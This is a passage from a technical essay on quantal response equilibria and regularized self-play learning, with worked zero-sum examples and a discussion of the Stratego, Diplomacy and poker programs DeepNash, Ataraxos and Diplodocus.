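With 30 runs, this formula gives 0.069, 0.143, 0.223, 0.916 and 1.322 when the model cooperates 14, 13, 12, 6 and 4 times, respectively. All five recur in the results of Jia and colleagues, across several two-action games, which suggests that many of their depth scores are just choice frequencies on another scale. If so, a model that deliberately cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma would get a low score for reasoning.

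The highest score, 4.225, has a similar explanation. In the games with an unknown opponent type, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 all receive it. If a model always takes the action that every level above 0 prefers, the likelihood keeps rising with τ and there is no best estimate. But a program has to stop adding levels somewhere, and if it stops at level 10 without rescaling the probabilities, the likelihood peaks at τ = (10!/2)^(1/10) ≈ 4.225. The four models therefore seem to have tied because their answers were perfectly consistent, and those answers may have needed only one step of reasoning.

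Noise can be mistaken for shallow reasoning in human data too. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that their level-k model cannot distinguish random players from more sophisticated players who make random errors. Its estimate of the share of level-0 players could be anywhere from 1 to 42 per cent.

#### Separating depth from precision

Depth is easier to see in games where each level takes a different action. In the Traveler's Dilemma with R = 2, the best response to a random claim is 96 or 97, and each additional step of reasoning lowers the claim by about 1. Depth then determines the centre of the claims, and precision determines their spread. Fitting one set of parameters to many games at once, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did, also helps, provided precision is stable across games.

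A more direct method is to ask players what they expect. Czermak, Feri and colleagues, in *Strategic sophistication of adolescents*, had subjects aged 10 to 17 choose an action, predict the opponent's choice and guess what the opponent predicted about them. Researchers can use the first prediction to estimate a player's λ without assuming that her beliefs are correct. Column in the first example plays Left 38 per cent of the time, which implies a λ of 0.59 if Column's beliefs are correct. If Column reports expecting Top 74 per cent of the time, the same choices imply a λ of 1, the true value. The second prediction gives evidence about the next step of the chain in noisy introspection.

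A researcher can ask a language model the same questions, but the answers need more care. If the model states its prediction before it chooses, the prediction becomes part of its input and may change its choice. Asking for predictions and choices in separate runs avoids this, but it doesn't show whether the model uses such a prediction when it chooses.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) introduces Albatross, a program that learns by self-play to respond to opponents and partners of any strength. During play, it estimates the other player's rationality as a single number, by maximum likelihood, using only the moves of the current episode. It can then adapt to the other player's mistakes without identifying their cause. The paper tests Albatross in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with a partner trained to imitate people.

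## Regularized games and the algorithms that solve them

Economists use the logit rule to describe players who make errors, while programmers use it to make self-play training converge. Programmers create a regularized game by adding a term to each player's payoff that rewards randomness or penalizes departures from a chosen strategy. The equilibrium that training reaches can be a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of the original game, even though no player has made an error or reasoned about other players' errors.

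### Entropy bonuses and reference strategies

Suppose each player maximizes her expected payoff plus α times the entropy of her own choice. This is the control-cost objective of the second section with α in place of 1/λ, and its only maximizer is the logit rule with λ = 1/α. When all players do this, each one's choice is a logit response to the others', so the Nash equilibria of the regularized game are exactly the logit equilibria of the original game with this λ. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) treats "entropy regularized Nash equilibria" and QRE as two names for one concept.

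A designer can also pull play towards a particular reference strategy ρ instead of towards uniform randomness. A player with probabilities pⱼ and expected payoffs πⱼ then maximizes

Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ − α KL(p, ρ), where KL(p, ρ) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/ρⱼ)

The KL divergence is zero when p equals ρ and grows as the two move apart. At the maximum, πⱼ − α ln(pⱼ/ρⱼ) is the same for every action, which gives

pⱼ = ρⱼ exp(πⱼ/α) / Σₖ ρₖ exp(πₖ/α)

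The player starts from the reference odds and shifts them towards better actions. Suppose ρ gives the first of two actions a probability of 70 per cent. If both actions have the same payoff, the player also takes the first 70 per cent of the time. If the second action's payoff is higher by α, she takes the first 46 per cent of the time. An action with zero probability under ρ keeps zero probability whatever its payoff. When ρ is uniform over n actions, the divergence equals ln n minus the entropy, so penalising the divergence is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus.

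The costly-attention reading in the second section led to the same formula, and the monotonicity axiom fails here for the same reason. Developers of language models also use this penalty when they train a model on human feedback. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, describe it as necessary for keeping the model close to a trusted reference.

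### A zero-sum example

The table gives Row's payoffs in a small zero-sum game. Column's payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column play A. For Row, A pays 5q − 2 more than B, and for Column it pays 2 − 5p more. Both players are indifferent when p = q = 0.4, which is the only Nash equilibrium and earns Row 0.2 on average. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the equilibrium solves

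logit(p) = (5q − 2)/α

logit(q) = (2 − 5p)/α

| α | λ | Row plays A | Column plays A | Exploitability | Upper bound (2α ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.517 | 0.427 | 0.316 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.449 | 0.380 | 0.139 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.063 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 | 0.14 |
| 0 | ∞ | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

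At α = 1, Row could gain 0.022 by never playing A and Column could gain 0.173 by never playing A. The total of 0.195 is about a seventh of the entropy bound from the third section. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that this exploitability is at most proportional to the weight of the KL penalty or entropy bonus.

This game has only one regularized equilibrium for each α, as does every two-player zero-sum game. Subtracting Column's bonus from Row's payoff, and Row's from Column's, changes nobody's best response and makes the regularized game zero-sum again. In a zero-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. If there were two equilibria, some player would therefore have two best responses to the same opponent strategy, which is impossible because a logit response is unique. The argument fails outside zero-sum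 games. For example, Ann and Bob's coordination game has three regularized equilibria when α is below 0.5.

### Why self-play cycles

Designers accept some exploitability because plain self-play may never reach an equilibrium. In the simplest form of mirror descent, each player repeatedly multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η × payoff), where the step size η controls how large each update is, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, each update adds η(5q − 2) to the log odds of p and η(2 − 5p) to the log odds of q.

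Starting from even play, Row's probability of playing A, p, rises and Column's, q, falls. Once q drops below 0.4, B becomes better for Row, and p starts to fall. Once p drops below 0.4, A becomes better for Column, and q starts to rise. When q passes 0.4, A becomes better for Row again, and the cycle repeats.

One can show that the chase never ends by tracking the players' distance from equilibrium. Let p\* and q\* be the equilibrium probabilities, and let D be the KL divergence of Row's current strategy from p\* plus that of Column's from q\*. If the steps are very small, D changes at the rate

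5(p − p\*)(q − q\*) − 5(p − p\*)(q − q\*) = 0

The first term comes from Row's learning and the second from Column's. They cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, so play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that the same thing happens in sequential games with hidden information if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Play then keeps returning close to where it started.

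Larger steps make the divergence worse. At η = 0.25, a small deviation from equilibrium grows by a factor of about 2.5 in each circuit of about 22 updates. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, point out that mirror descent can cycle, diverge or become chaotic even in rock-paper-scissors.

With very small steps, the average strategy converges to equilibrium. The log odds of p return to their starting value after each circuit, so the average of 5q − 2 over the circuit is zero and q averages 0.4. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this average-iterate convergence from last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategies themselves approach equilibrium. A program that stores its strategy as a table can keep a running average, but this is hard with a neural network because averaging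 the weights of two networks does not average their play. Using the final network as it stands requires last-iterate convergence.

Regularization provides it. Subtract a KL penalty of weight α from each player's payoff, and let p\* and q\* now stand for the regularized equilibrium. The two game terms still cancel, and D changes at the rate

−α [(p − p\*)(logit(p) − logit(p\*)) + (q − q\*)(logit(q) − logit(q\*))]

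Log odds rise with probability, so both products are positive unless play is already at the equilibrium. Their sum is at least D, so D shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). Perolat and colleagues proved exponential convergence of this kind for a class of sequential games that includes all two-player zero-sum ones. A larger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the limit further from the Nash equilibrium.

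Methods without regularization penalties can also stop the cycling. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) pursues last-iterate convergence this way, through a learning process called BNN dynamics.

### Smoothed fictitious play and Boltzmann Q-learning

Two older learning rules also lead to QRE, and neither requires players to reason about each other's thinking. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In zero-sum games these frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but the players keep switching between definite actions. Smoothed fictitious play replaces the best response with a logit response. If the frequencies settle, each player's frequencies must equal her logit response to the other's, which is the definition of a QRE. Small changes in the frequencies change a logit response only slightly,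 so current play settles too.

Averaging is essential in this example, as it was in asymmetric matching pennies at λ = 3. If both players respond at λ = 1 only to the latest probabilities, play spirals away from the QRE.

Boltzmann Q-learning needs even less information. A player estimates the payoff of each of her actions and chooses among them by the logit rule with λ = 1/α. After each round, she moves her estimate for the action she took part of the way towards the payoff she received. She need not observe the opponent's action or know that there is an opponent. If play settles, her estimates match the true expected payoffs, so both players are again making logit responses to each other. Perolat and colleagues credit David Leslie and E. J. Collins with showing, in 2005, that smoothing choices in this way can guarantee convergence.

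According to Garrido-Merchán, one known failure of noisy independent learning is that it can select the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer choice against an unpredictable partner, over one that pays everyone more. In the effort game of the second section, the path of logit equilibria also led to low effort.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced magnetic mirror descent, which adds a pull towards a reference strategy, called the magnet, to each update. Both players carry out the following steps at the same time:

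1. Compute the expected payoff πⱼ of each action against the opponent's current strategy.
2. Find the new probabilities p′ that maximize Σⱼ p′ⱼπⱼ − α KL(p′, ρ) − (1/η) KL(p′, p). The first penalty pulls the player towards the magnet ρ, and the second keeps her near her current strategy p.
3. Replace p with p′ and repeat.

The maximization in step 2 has an explicit solution:

p′ⱼ ∝ [pⱼ ρⱼ^(αη) exp(ηπⱼ)]^(1/(1+αη))

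In logarithms, the new strategy is a weighted average of the old one and the regularized best response ρⱼ exp(πⱼ/α), which has weight αη/(1 + αη). Chen and Zhang use the same property to analyse a related algorithm for games with more players. If an update leaves the strategy p unchanged, p equals the regularized best response. When this holds for both players, they are at the regularized equilibrium, which is a logit QRE if the magnet is uniform.

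In the example, let α = 1 and η = 0.25, with a uniform magnet. Each update then keeps 80 per cent of a player's current log odds and adds 20 per cent of the log odds of her logit response. From even play, A pays Row 0.5 more than B and pays Column 0.5 less, so the first update moves Row to 52.5 per cent A and Column to 47.5. Play still circles, but inwards:

| Updates | Row plays A | Column plays A |
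|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 53.4% | 39.0% |
| 10 | 49.0% | 37.3% |
| 20 | 48.8% | 39.4% |
| Limit | 48.9% | 39.1% |

Sokota and colleagues proved that the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη with every update, as long as η is at most α/L². L measures how strongly payoffs react to changes in strategy, and for a payoff table it can be the largest absolute entry. Here L = 2 and α = 1, so the largest step size the theorem covers is η = 0.25, and each update at that size removes at least a fifth of the divergence. With α = 0, the limit on η is zero, so the theorem doesn't cover any positive step size.

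The theorem assumes exact payoffs. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a version that estimates payoffs from a fixed set of recorded games, but the limit is the regularized equilibrium of the estimated game.

In games with several moves, the guarantee covers a version that represents a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of a player's moves. Applying the update separately at each decision is simpler, and a fixed point of that method is an agent QRE if the magnet is uniform. Sokota and colleagues had no proof that this simpler version converges, but it converged in all four small games they tried, including two simplified forms of poker.

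For neural networks, *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a variant with a uniform magnet, which turns the first penalty into an ordinary entropy bonus. A clipping rule from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, replaces the second penalty. *EMAgnet* (2026) reports earlier findings that generic methods such as PPO, with strong uniform regularization, matched or beat more specialized deep reinforcement-learning methods in five large games with hidden information.

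### Regularized Nash Dynamics

Perolat and colleagues wanted the Nash equilibrium of the original game and not a regularized substitute. Their method, which later work calls Regularized Nash Dynamics, repeatedly solves a regularized game and moves the reference:

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player, initially uniform.
2. Transform the reward. If Row takes action a and Column takes action b, Row receives r(a, b) − α ln(p(a)/ρ(a)) + α ln(q(b)/σ(b)), where r is the original payoff, p and q are the current strategies, and ρ and σ are the references. Column receives the negative of this amount.
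3. Let both players learn until they reach the transformed game's only equilibrium.
4. Make that equilibrium the new reference and return to step 2.

The transformation lowers a player's payoff for an action she takes more often than her reference policy does, and raises her opponent's payoff by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. Averaged over Row's actions, this amount is α times the KL divergence of Row's policy from her reference policy.

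Replacing the reference works because the penalty is zero at the reference. If the references form a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating, whatever α is. Otherwise, each replacement reduces the KL divergence from the Nash equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new and old references, so the references keep getting closer to the equilibrium until they stop changing. The table applies the method to the example with α = 1 throughout.

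| Games solved | Row plays A | Column plays A | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.060 |
| 7 | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.022 |

The first solution is the QRE at λ = 1, and the later ones spiral in towards 0.4. After seven games, exploitability is lower than in the QRE at α = 0.1, even though the penalty's weight has not been reduced.

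Perolat and colleagues proved that the method converges if each transformed game is solved exactly and every Nash equilibrium of the original game gives all actions positive probability. They conjectured that the second condition is unnecessary. This condition is severe, since sensible poker players never fold an unbeatable hand. Holeček and Lisý describe the method as provably convergent to a Nash equilibrium without mentioning the second condition.

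### Reducing the regularization

With a fixed uniform magnet, magnetic mirror descent solves for a QRE, so its exploitability generally stays above zero however long training lasts. Lowering α during training (annealing) or letting the magnet trail behind the current strategy can bring play closer to a Nash equilibrium. In Sokota and colleagues' tests on small games, both variants performed about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for solving poker games, but CFR+, an improved form of that method, did best. Holeček and Lisý know of no convergence proof for either variant.

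Annealing has a guarantee if one runs the algorithm at a fixed α until it is close to the QRE, then lowers α and repeats. The fixed-α theorem covers each stage, and the entropy bound implies that exploitability approaches zero as α shrinks. But the maximum step size also shrinks. In the example at α = 0.1, η can be at most 0.025, and the guaranteed reduction in divergence is only 0.25 per cent per update, compared with 20 per cent at α = 1. In practice, programmers lower α on a schedule without waiting for convergence, which the theorem doesn't cover.

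The evidence for annealing in Regularized Nash Dynamics is also experimental. In Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck, Perolat and colleagues lowered α exponentially from 1 to 0.05 and reached an exploitability of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the best earlier method they cite. Training could diverge when α was very low. When they replaced the reference instead, they could keep α high, and the result was less sensitive to the exact value of α. *EMAgnet* notes that a trailing magnet had outpaced annealing only in programs that store strategies as tables, and proposes, for neural networks, a reference that adapts during training.

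### A setting, not an estimate

In the laboratory studies of earlier sections, analysts inferred λ from people's choices, but in regularized training the programmer sets α before play begins, usually for its effect on convergence. At α = 1, Row plays A 49 per cent of the time although B has a slightly higher payoff. This loses 0.022 in the original game but is an exact best response in the game the program was trained on, so it is not evidence that the program misjudged the payoffs. As with λ, the effect of α depends on the unit of payoff, so doubling every payoff changes play exactly as halving α would.

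An observer also cannot always recover α from the final strategies. If Regularized Nash Dynamics stops after the second game in the table, an analyst who fits a separate λ to each player would get 1.2 for Row and 3.8 for Column, although α was 1 for both. The fit assumes a uniform reference, but the players' reference was the solution to the first game.

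## Regularized training in Stratego, Diplomacy and poker

The convergence results in the previous section mostly assume that a program can calculate payoffs exactly. In a large game, a neural network has to estimate them, and programmers often adjust the trained policy before it plays. The main programs described here were trained with an entropy bonus or a penalty for deviating from a reference strategy. That bonus or penalty defines the equilibrium that training targets, but the finished program may play quite differently.

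### DeepNash

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces on a board in secret and then take turns to move. When two pieces meet, the players reveal them and the weaker one leaves the board. Capturing the opponent's flag wins the game. A Stratego player has to consider more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used Regularized Nash Dynamics to train a program called DeepNash without human games or search. The penalty's weight α stayed at 0.2, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Every 10,000 to 100,000 learning steps, a slowly updated copy of the current policy became the new reference policy. The training program blended the old reference into the new one to avoid a sudden change.

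In theory this process ends at a Nash equilibrium, where a move that throws away a won game has zero probability. DeepNash kept giving such moves small probabilities. A 0.1 per cent chance of a blunder at each turn becomes a 39 per cent chance of at least one over 500 turns, and an opponent who knows this can make harmless moves until one happens.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the agent's errors to the formula that converts the network's scores into probabilities, since it never produces an exact zero. Their learning rule is another likely cause, because it stops pushing a move's score away from zero once the score reaches 2 or -2. Two scores can then differ by only about 4, so even the worst move keeps about 1/55 of the best move's probability. This minimum is the same for a move that loses the game as for one that loses a minor piece, whereas the logit rule would make the first much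 rarer. Errors at the minimum therefore resemble uniform trembles more than quantal responses.

To reduce errors, late in training and during play, DeepNash drops any move with a probability below 3 per cent, unless that would leave no moves, and rounds the remaining probabilities. In play it also looks two steps ahead and rejects moves that appear to be obvious mistakes. This check affected under 1.5 per cent of its turns against people.

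In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the games website Gravon and reached third place in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues conclude that the method converges to an ε-equilibrium in Stratego. Their evidence is DeepNash's win rate, but a high win rate against particular opponents puts no upper limit on ε.

### Ataraxos

In November 2025, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues introduced a much stronger program, Ataraxos, in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*. An expanded version of the paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explains Ataraxos's training in detail.

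Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. The arranging network is trained with an entropy bonus, and the moving network with a KL penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy. The reference picks a movable piece at random, then picks one of that piece's legal moves at random. If one piece has a single legal move and another has nine, the reference gives the single move a probability of 50 per cent and each of the nine about 6 per cent. A uniform reference would give each move 10 per cent and so favour pieces with many moves, much as the logit rule favoured duplicated actions in Rogers and colleagues' matching pennies game.

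The penalty's weight at training iteration n is 0.05/n^0.3, so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 iterations. The learning rate also falls, to a twentieth of its starting value. Sokota and colleagues attribute the program's stable progress to keeping the size of updates in proportion to the strength of regularization, as the theorem on magnetic mirror descent would suggest. The program's play remained underdeveloped when they weakened the penalty too slowly. When they weakened it too fast, play improved quickly at first, but the policy lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

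Before each move, Ataraxos also searches:

1. A third network, trained to guess hidden pieces, samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. The program tries each legal move against these arrangements and lets the moving network play both sides for the next 39 moves. It does this about 1,000 times in total.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value vⱼ for each move j.
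4. It performs one update of magnetic mirror descent and draws its move from the result.

The update in step 4 chooses the probabilities p that maximize

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − 0.002 KL(p, ρ) − 0.02 KL(p, π)

where ρ is the near-random reference and π is the moving network's own policy. The solution is proportional to exp(vⱼ/0.022), multiplied by powers of ρⱼ and πⱼ. If search rates one move 0.022 above another, which is about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of winning, it multiplies the odds between them by 2.7.

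Sokota and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure what each part of the search contributes. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64 per cent.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Moving network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the penalty towards the near-random reference | 2174 |
| Search without the penalty towards the network's own policy | 1733 |
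| Search that guesses hidden pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2148 |

Without the second penalty, the program responds very sharply to its own estimates and plays far worse than it does without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that such a search fits quirks of the moving network that other opponents don't share. A graded response can therefore be better when the values are only estimates. The near-random reference contributes much less at this stage, and the 44 points it adds are within the margin of error.

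Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. He won one, drew four and lost 15. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. This makes the match a better test of exploitability than games against opponents who did not know this, although a stronger attacker might find a weakness he missed. Visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship won two of 40 demonstration games against the program.

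DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 championship, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues also point out that Gravon had already lost most of its players when DeepNash had its earlier success there, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The DeepNash estimate relies partly on one author's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos trained on about 160 million games, compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

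### Why a human reference matters in Diplomacy

Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so a program close to any equilibrium is safe against every opponent. Playing close to an equilibrium gives no such guarantee in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, and players can rarely win without cooperating. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

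A program that learns only from its own copies can develop conventions that people don't follow. Suppose that in Ann and Bob's coordination game, people choose u in one role and l in the other, each 70 per cent of the time. Self-play may settle on (u, l) or (d, r), and either earns a program 1 against its copy. Against a person, a program that settled on (u, l) earns 0.7 on average, while one that settled on (d, r) earns 0.3.

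A uniform reference can't help select a convention, because it gives both equal weight. If the human frequencies are the reference and α is above about 0.27, there is only one regularized equilibrium, and it favours (u, l). At α = 0.5, each player follows the human convention 93 per cent of the time. With a weaker penalty, the outcome depends more on where training starts. At α = 0.25, there is a second stable equilibrium in which both players follow the other convention 93 per cent of the time, but training that starts from the human frequencies still moves towards (u, l).

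*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in DORA, an earlier program that learned by self-play from scratch. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy and did very well among copies of itself in the seven-player game, but it played poorly with human-like agents. Starting self-play from a policy that imitates people helped somewhat, but the program still drifted away from human play as training continued.

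The same caution applies to Ataraxos's results in other games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, two copies of a version trained for that game averaged a record 24.65, but this doesn't show how well the program would play with a person.

### piKL and Diplodocus

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the human reference in place during search. Their method, piKL, maximizes expected payoff minus α times the KL divergence from a policy trained to imitate people. (They write α as λ, but it is the inverse of the λ used for quantal responses here.) In Diplomacy, piKL simulates repeated play of the current turn, with every player choosing each time by a logit rule that combines the imitation policy with each action's average payoff so far. Jacob and colleagues proved that these repetitions lead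 to an equilibrium in which each player's policy is optimal once the penalty is included.

They first tested the idea in chess and Go, where ordinary tree search behaves approximately like penalized maximization. The penalty is a KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so the probabilities don't exactly follow the logit formula. For chess players rated around 1900, an imitation network predicted 53.2 per cent of moves, and adding a short search raised this to 54.3 per cent. In Go, search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. Some versions predicted human moves better than the imitation network did and also beat it in more than 90 per cent of games.

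The gains in accuracy are small, but they are evidence that human play combines habit with a graded response to payoffs. The best setting for players rated 1900 also gave estimated payoffs more influence than the best setting for those rated 1100 or 1500. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and notice smaller differences in value. In a quantal response model, they would have a higher λ. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and was a substantially stronger player.

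Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single penalty weight with a probability distribution over weights. In each repetition of the simulated turn, every player draws a weight at random. Players with a large weight stay close to how humans play, while those with a small weight mostly try to maximize their payoff. The distribution is common knowledge in the model, but each player's weight is private. This is essentially a heterogeneous QRE with a human reference policy instead of a uniform one.

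Their program, Diplodocus, applies this model during self-play training and before each move in a game. It considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and draws weights from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It plays the policy computed for a weight of 0.0001, although the other players in its model expect it to draw from all four weights. On the first turn it uses larger weights, and plays the policy for 0.01, to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

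Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in 200 games of no-press Diplomacy with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The programs included two versions of Diplodocus trained with different penalty weights, and BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the imitation policy. The "High" version of Diplodocus never used a weight below 0.01. A player's score depends on its share of supply centres, with extra credit for larger holdings, and seven equal players would average 14.3 per cent.

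| Program | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27 ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26 ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23 ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13 ± 3% | 32 |

Regular participants are those who played at least five games, ranked by Elo. Diplodocus-High is nearly three standard errors from DORA but less than one from BRBot, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone don't clearly separate Diplodocus-High from BRBot. In a separate test against a mixed group of programs, both versions of Diplodocus scored at least 28 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13.

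BRBot plays a best response to the imitation policy, so it should have been hard to improve on if people played exactly as that policy does. Bakhtin and colleagues say that people are less likely than the policy to make very bad moves, so BRBot relies on mistakes that people seldom make. Diplodocus's model of people includes a response to payoffs, which makes very bad moves rarer.

Meta also used this kind of planning in Cicero, its 2022 program for the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by message. Cicero's reference policy was an imitation policy that took into account the board and the conversation so far. The planner used it to predict the other players' moves and choose Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages consistent with the plan.

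### Poker and smaller games

The best-known poker programs build on a different method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). For every decision, CFR keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the strategy in use, and gives more probability to actions with a positive total. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium, without needing a reference strategy or penalty.

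The standard form of counterfactual regret minimization stores a table with a number for every action in every distinguishable situation. According to Perolat and colleagues, researchers have applied it to games with up to 10^14 such situations, far fewer than Stratego has. *DREAM* (2020) replaces the table with neural networks and reaches an ε-equilibrium in which ε is proportional to the networks' error. Poker programs can also search by splitting the game into parts according to what all players can see. The computation this search requires grows with the number of possible hidden hands.

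In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) questioned whether neural networks need these specialized methods. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust a network directly to make successful actions more likely. Researchers had largely dismissed them for games with hidden information because simple self-play seemed to fail. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs to compute exact exploitability in five large games and carried out more than 7,000 training runs. Neural methods based on CFR, fictitious play or double oracle (which builds a set of strategies by adding best responses) did not outperform the generic policy-gradient methods.

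Exploitability is stronger evidence about closeness to equilibrium than a match record, since it accounts for every possible opponent. In small games, where a program can still use tables, CFR+ did better than magnetic mirror descent, so the results don't show that regularized learning is best there.

Some theory now supports policy gradients too. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that one such method gets close to a regularized equilibrium at some point in training. The final network may not be the closest one, so a developer may have to test several saved versions.

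Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer trains its policy partly in games generated by a learned model of the rules. The model first trains for 1,000 or 2,000 steps without influencing the policy, because practising in a very inaccurate model would harm the policy. Any remaining error in the model shifts the equilibrium that the policy approaches, as do errors in payoffs estimated from recorded games. Holeček and Lisý compare NashDreamer with Regularized Nash Dynamics and magnetic mirror descent in Leduc poker, two sizes of the bidding game Goofspiel, a small version of Battleship and a form of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, training each method ten times.

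Strong play doesn't always require elaborate regularization. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for the strategy game Generals.io trained by ordinary policy-gradient self-play, with wins and losses as the only reward. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results don't measure its exploitability, and a program can be superhuman without being close to any equilibrium.

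### Three purposes of regularization

DeepNash and the Stratego version of Ataraxos use regularization to make self-play converge. Diplodocus uses it to select, from many possible ways of playing, one that works with people. Regularization can also encourage exploration. An entropy bonus keeps a program trying actions that currently look slightly worse, which tests its estimates of them.

One penalty often serves several of these purposes. Bakhtin and colleagues note that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a penalty for departing from human play mainly to explore and to learn from fewer games. In Stratego, an Ataraxos policy that loses its randomness too early can't learn much more, so the penalty helps exploration as well as convergence. In Hanabi, all players share one score, so cycling caused by opposed interests can't occur. The entropy bonus for that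 game falls by only about a fifth during training and probably serves mainly to keep the players exploring.

| Program | Reference strategy | Penalty weight | What the program plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Its own earlier policies | 0.2 throughout | The trained policy without rare moves |
| Ataraxos (moves in Stratego) | Near-random play | Falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 | One search update of the trained policy |
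| Diplodocus | Imitation of people | A distribution of weights | The policy for a very small weight |

None of these programs plays exactly the QRE that its penalty might suggest. DeepNash is designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, and it sets the probability of rare moves to zero, whereas a QRE gives every action positive probability. Ataraxos's moving network could have approached an agent QRE, with the near-random reference in place of a uniform one, if it had trained to convergence at a fixed penalty weight. But the weight kept changing, and the network learned from at most a quarter of moves, those with the largest estimated gains or losses, which alters the average update. Search then changes the policy further.

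Diplodocus approximately solves for a heterogeneous QRE over a limited list of actions. It uses that equilibrium to model all the players, but its own move comes from the least regularized type in the model and is close to a best response to the others. An analyst who took the program's training as a description of its play would expect many more human-like errors than it makes.

If developers use regularization only for exploration, they can remove it after training by having the program always take its most probable action. A QRE might then describe the program during training but not the version people play against.

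### Testing whether a trained agent plays a QRE

Low exploitability isn't enough to show that a QRE describes a trained agent, because an ε-equilibrium need not be a QRE. In the small zero-sum game of the previous section, Regularized Nash Dynamics was about as exploitable after five games as the QRE at α = 0.2. But both players then played B more often than A, even though A had the higher payoff for each of them, which no regular QRE allows.

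A direct test compares the agent's probabilities with the values of its actions. If the agent is at a regularized equilibrium with reference ρ and weight α, any two actions j and k at the same decision satisfy

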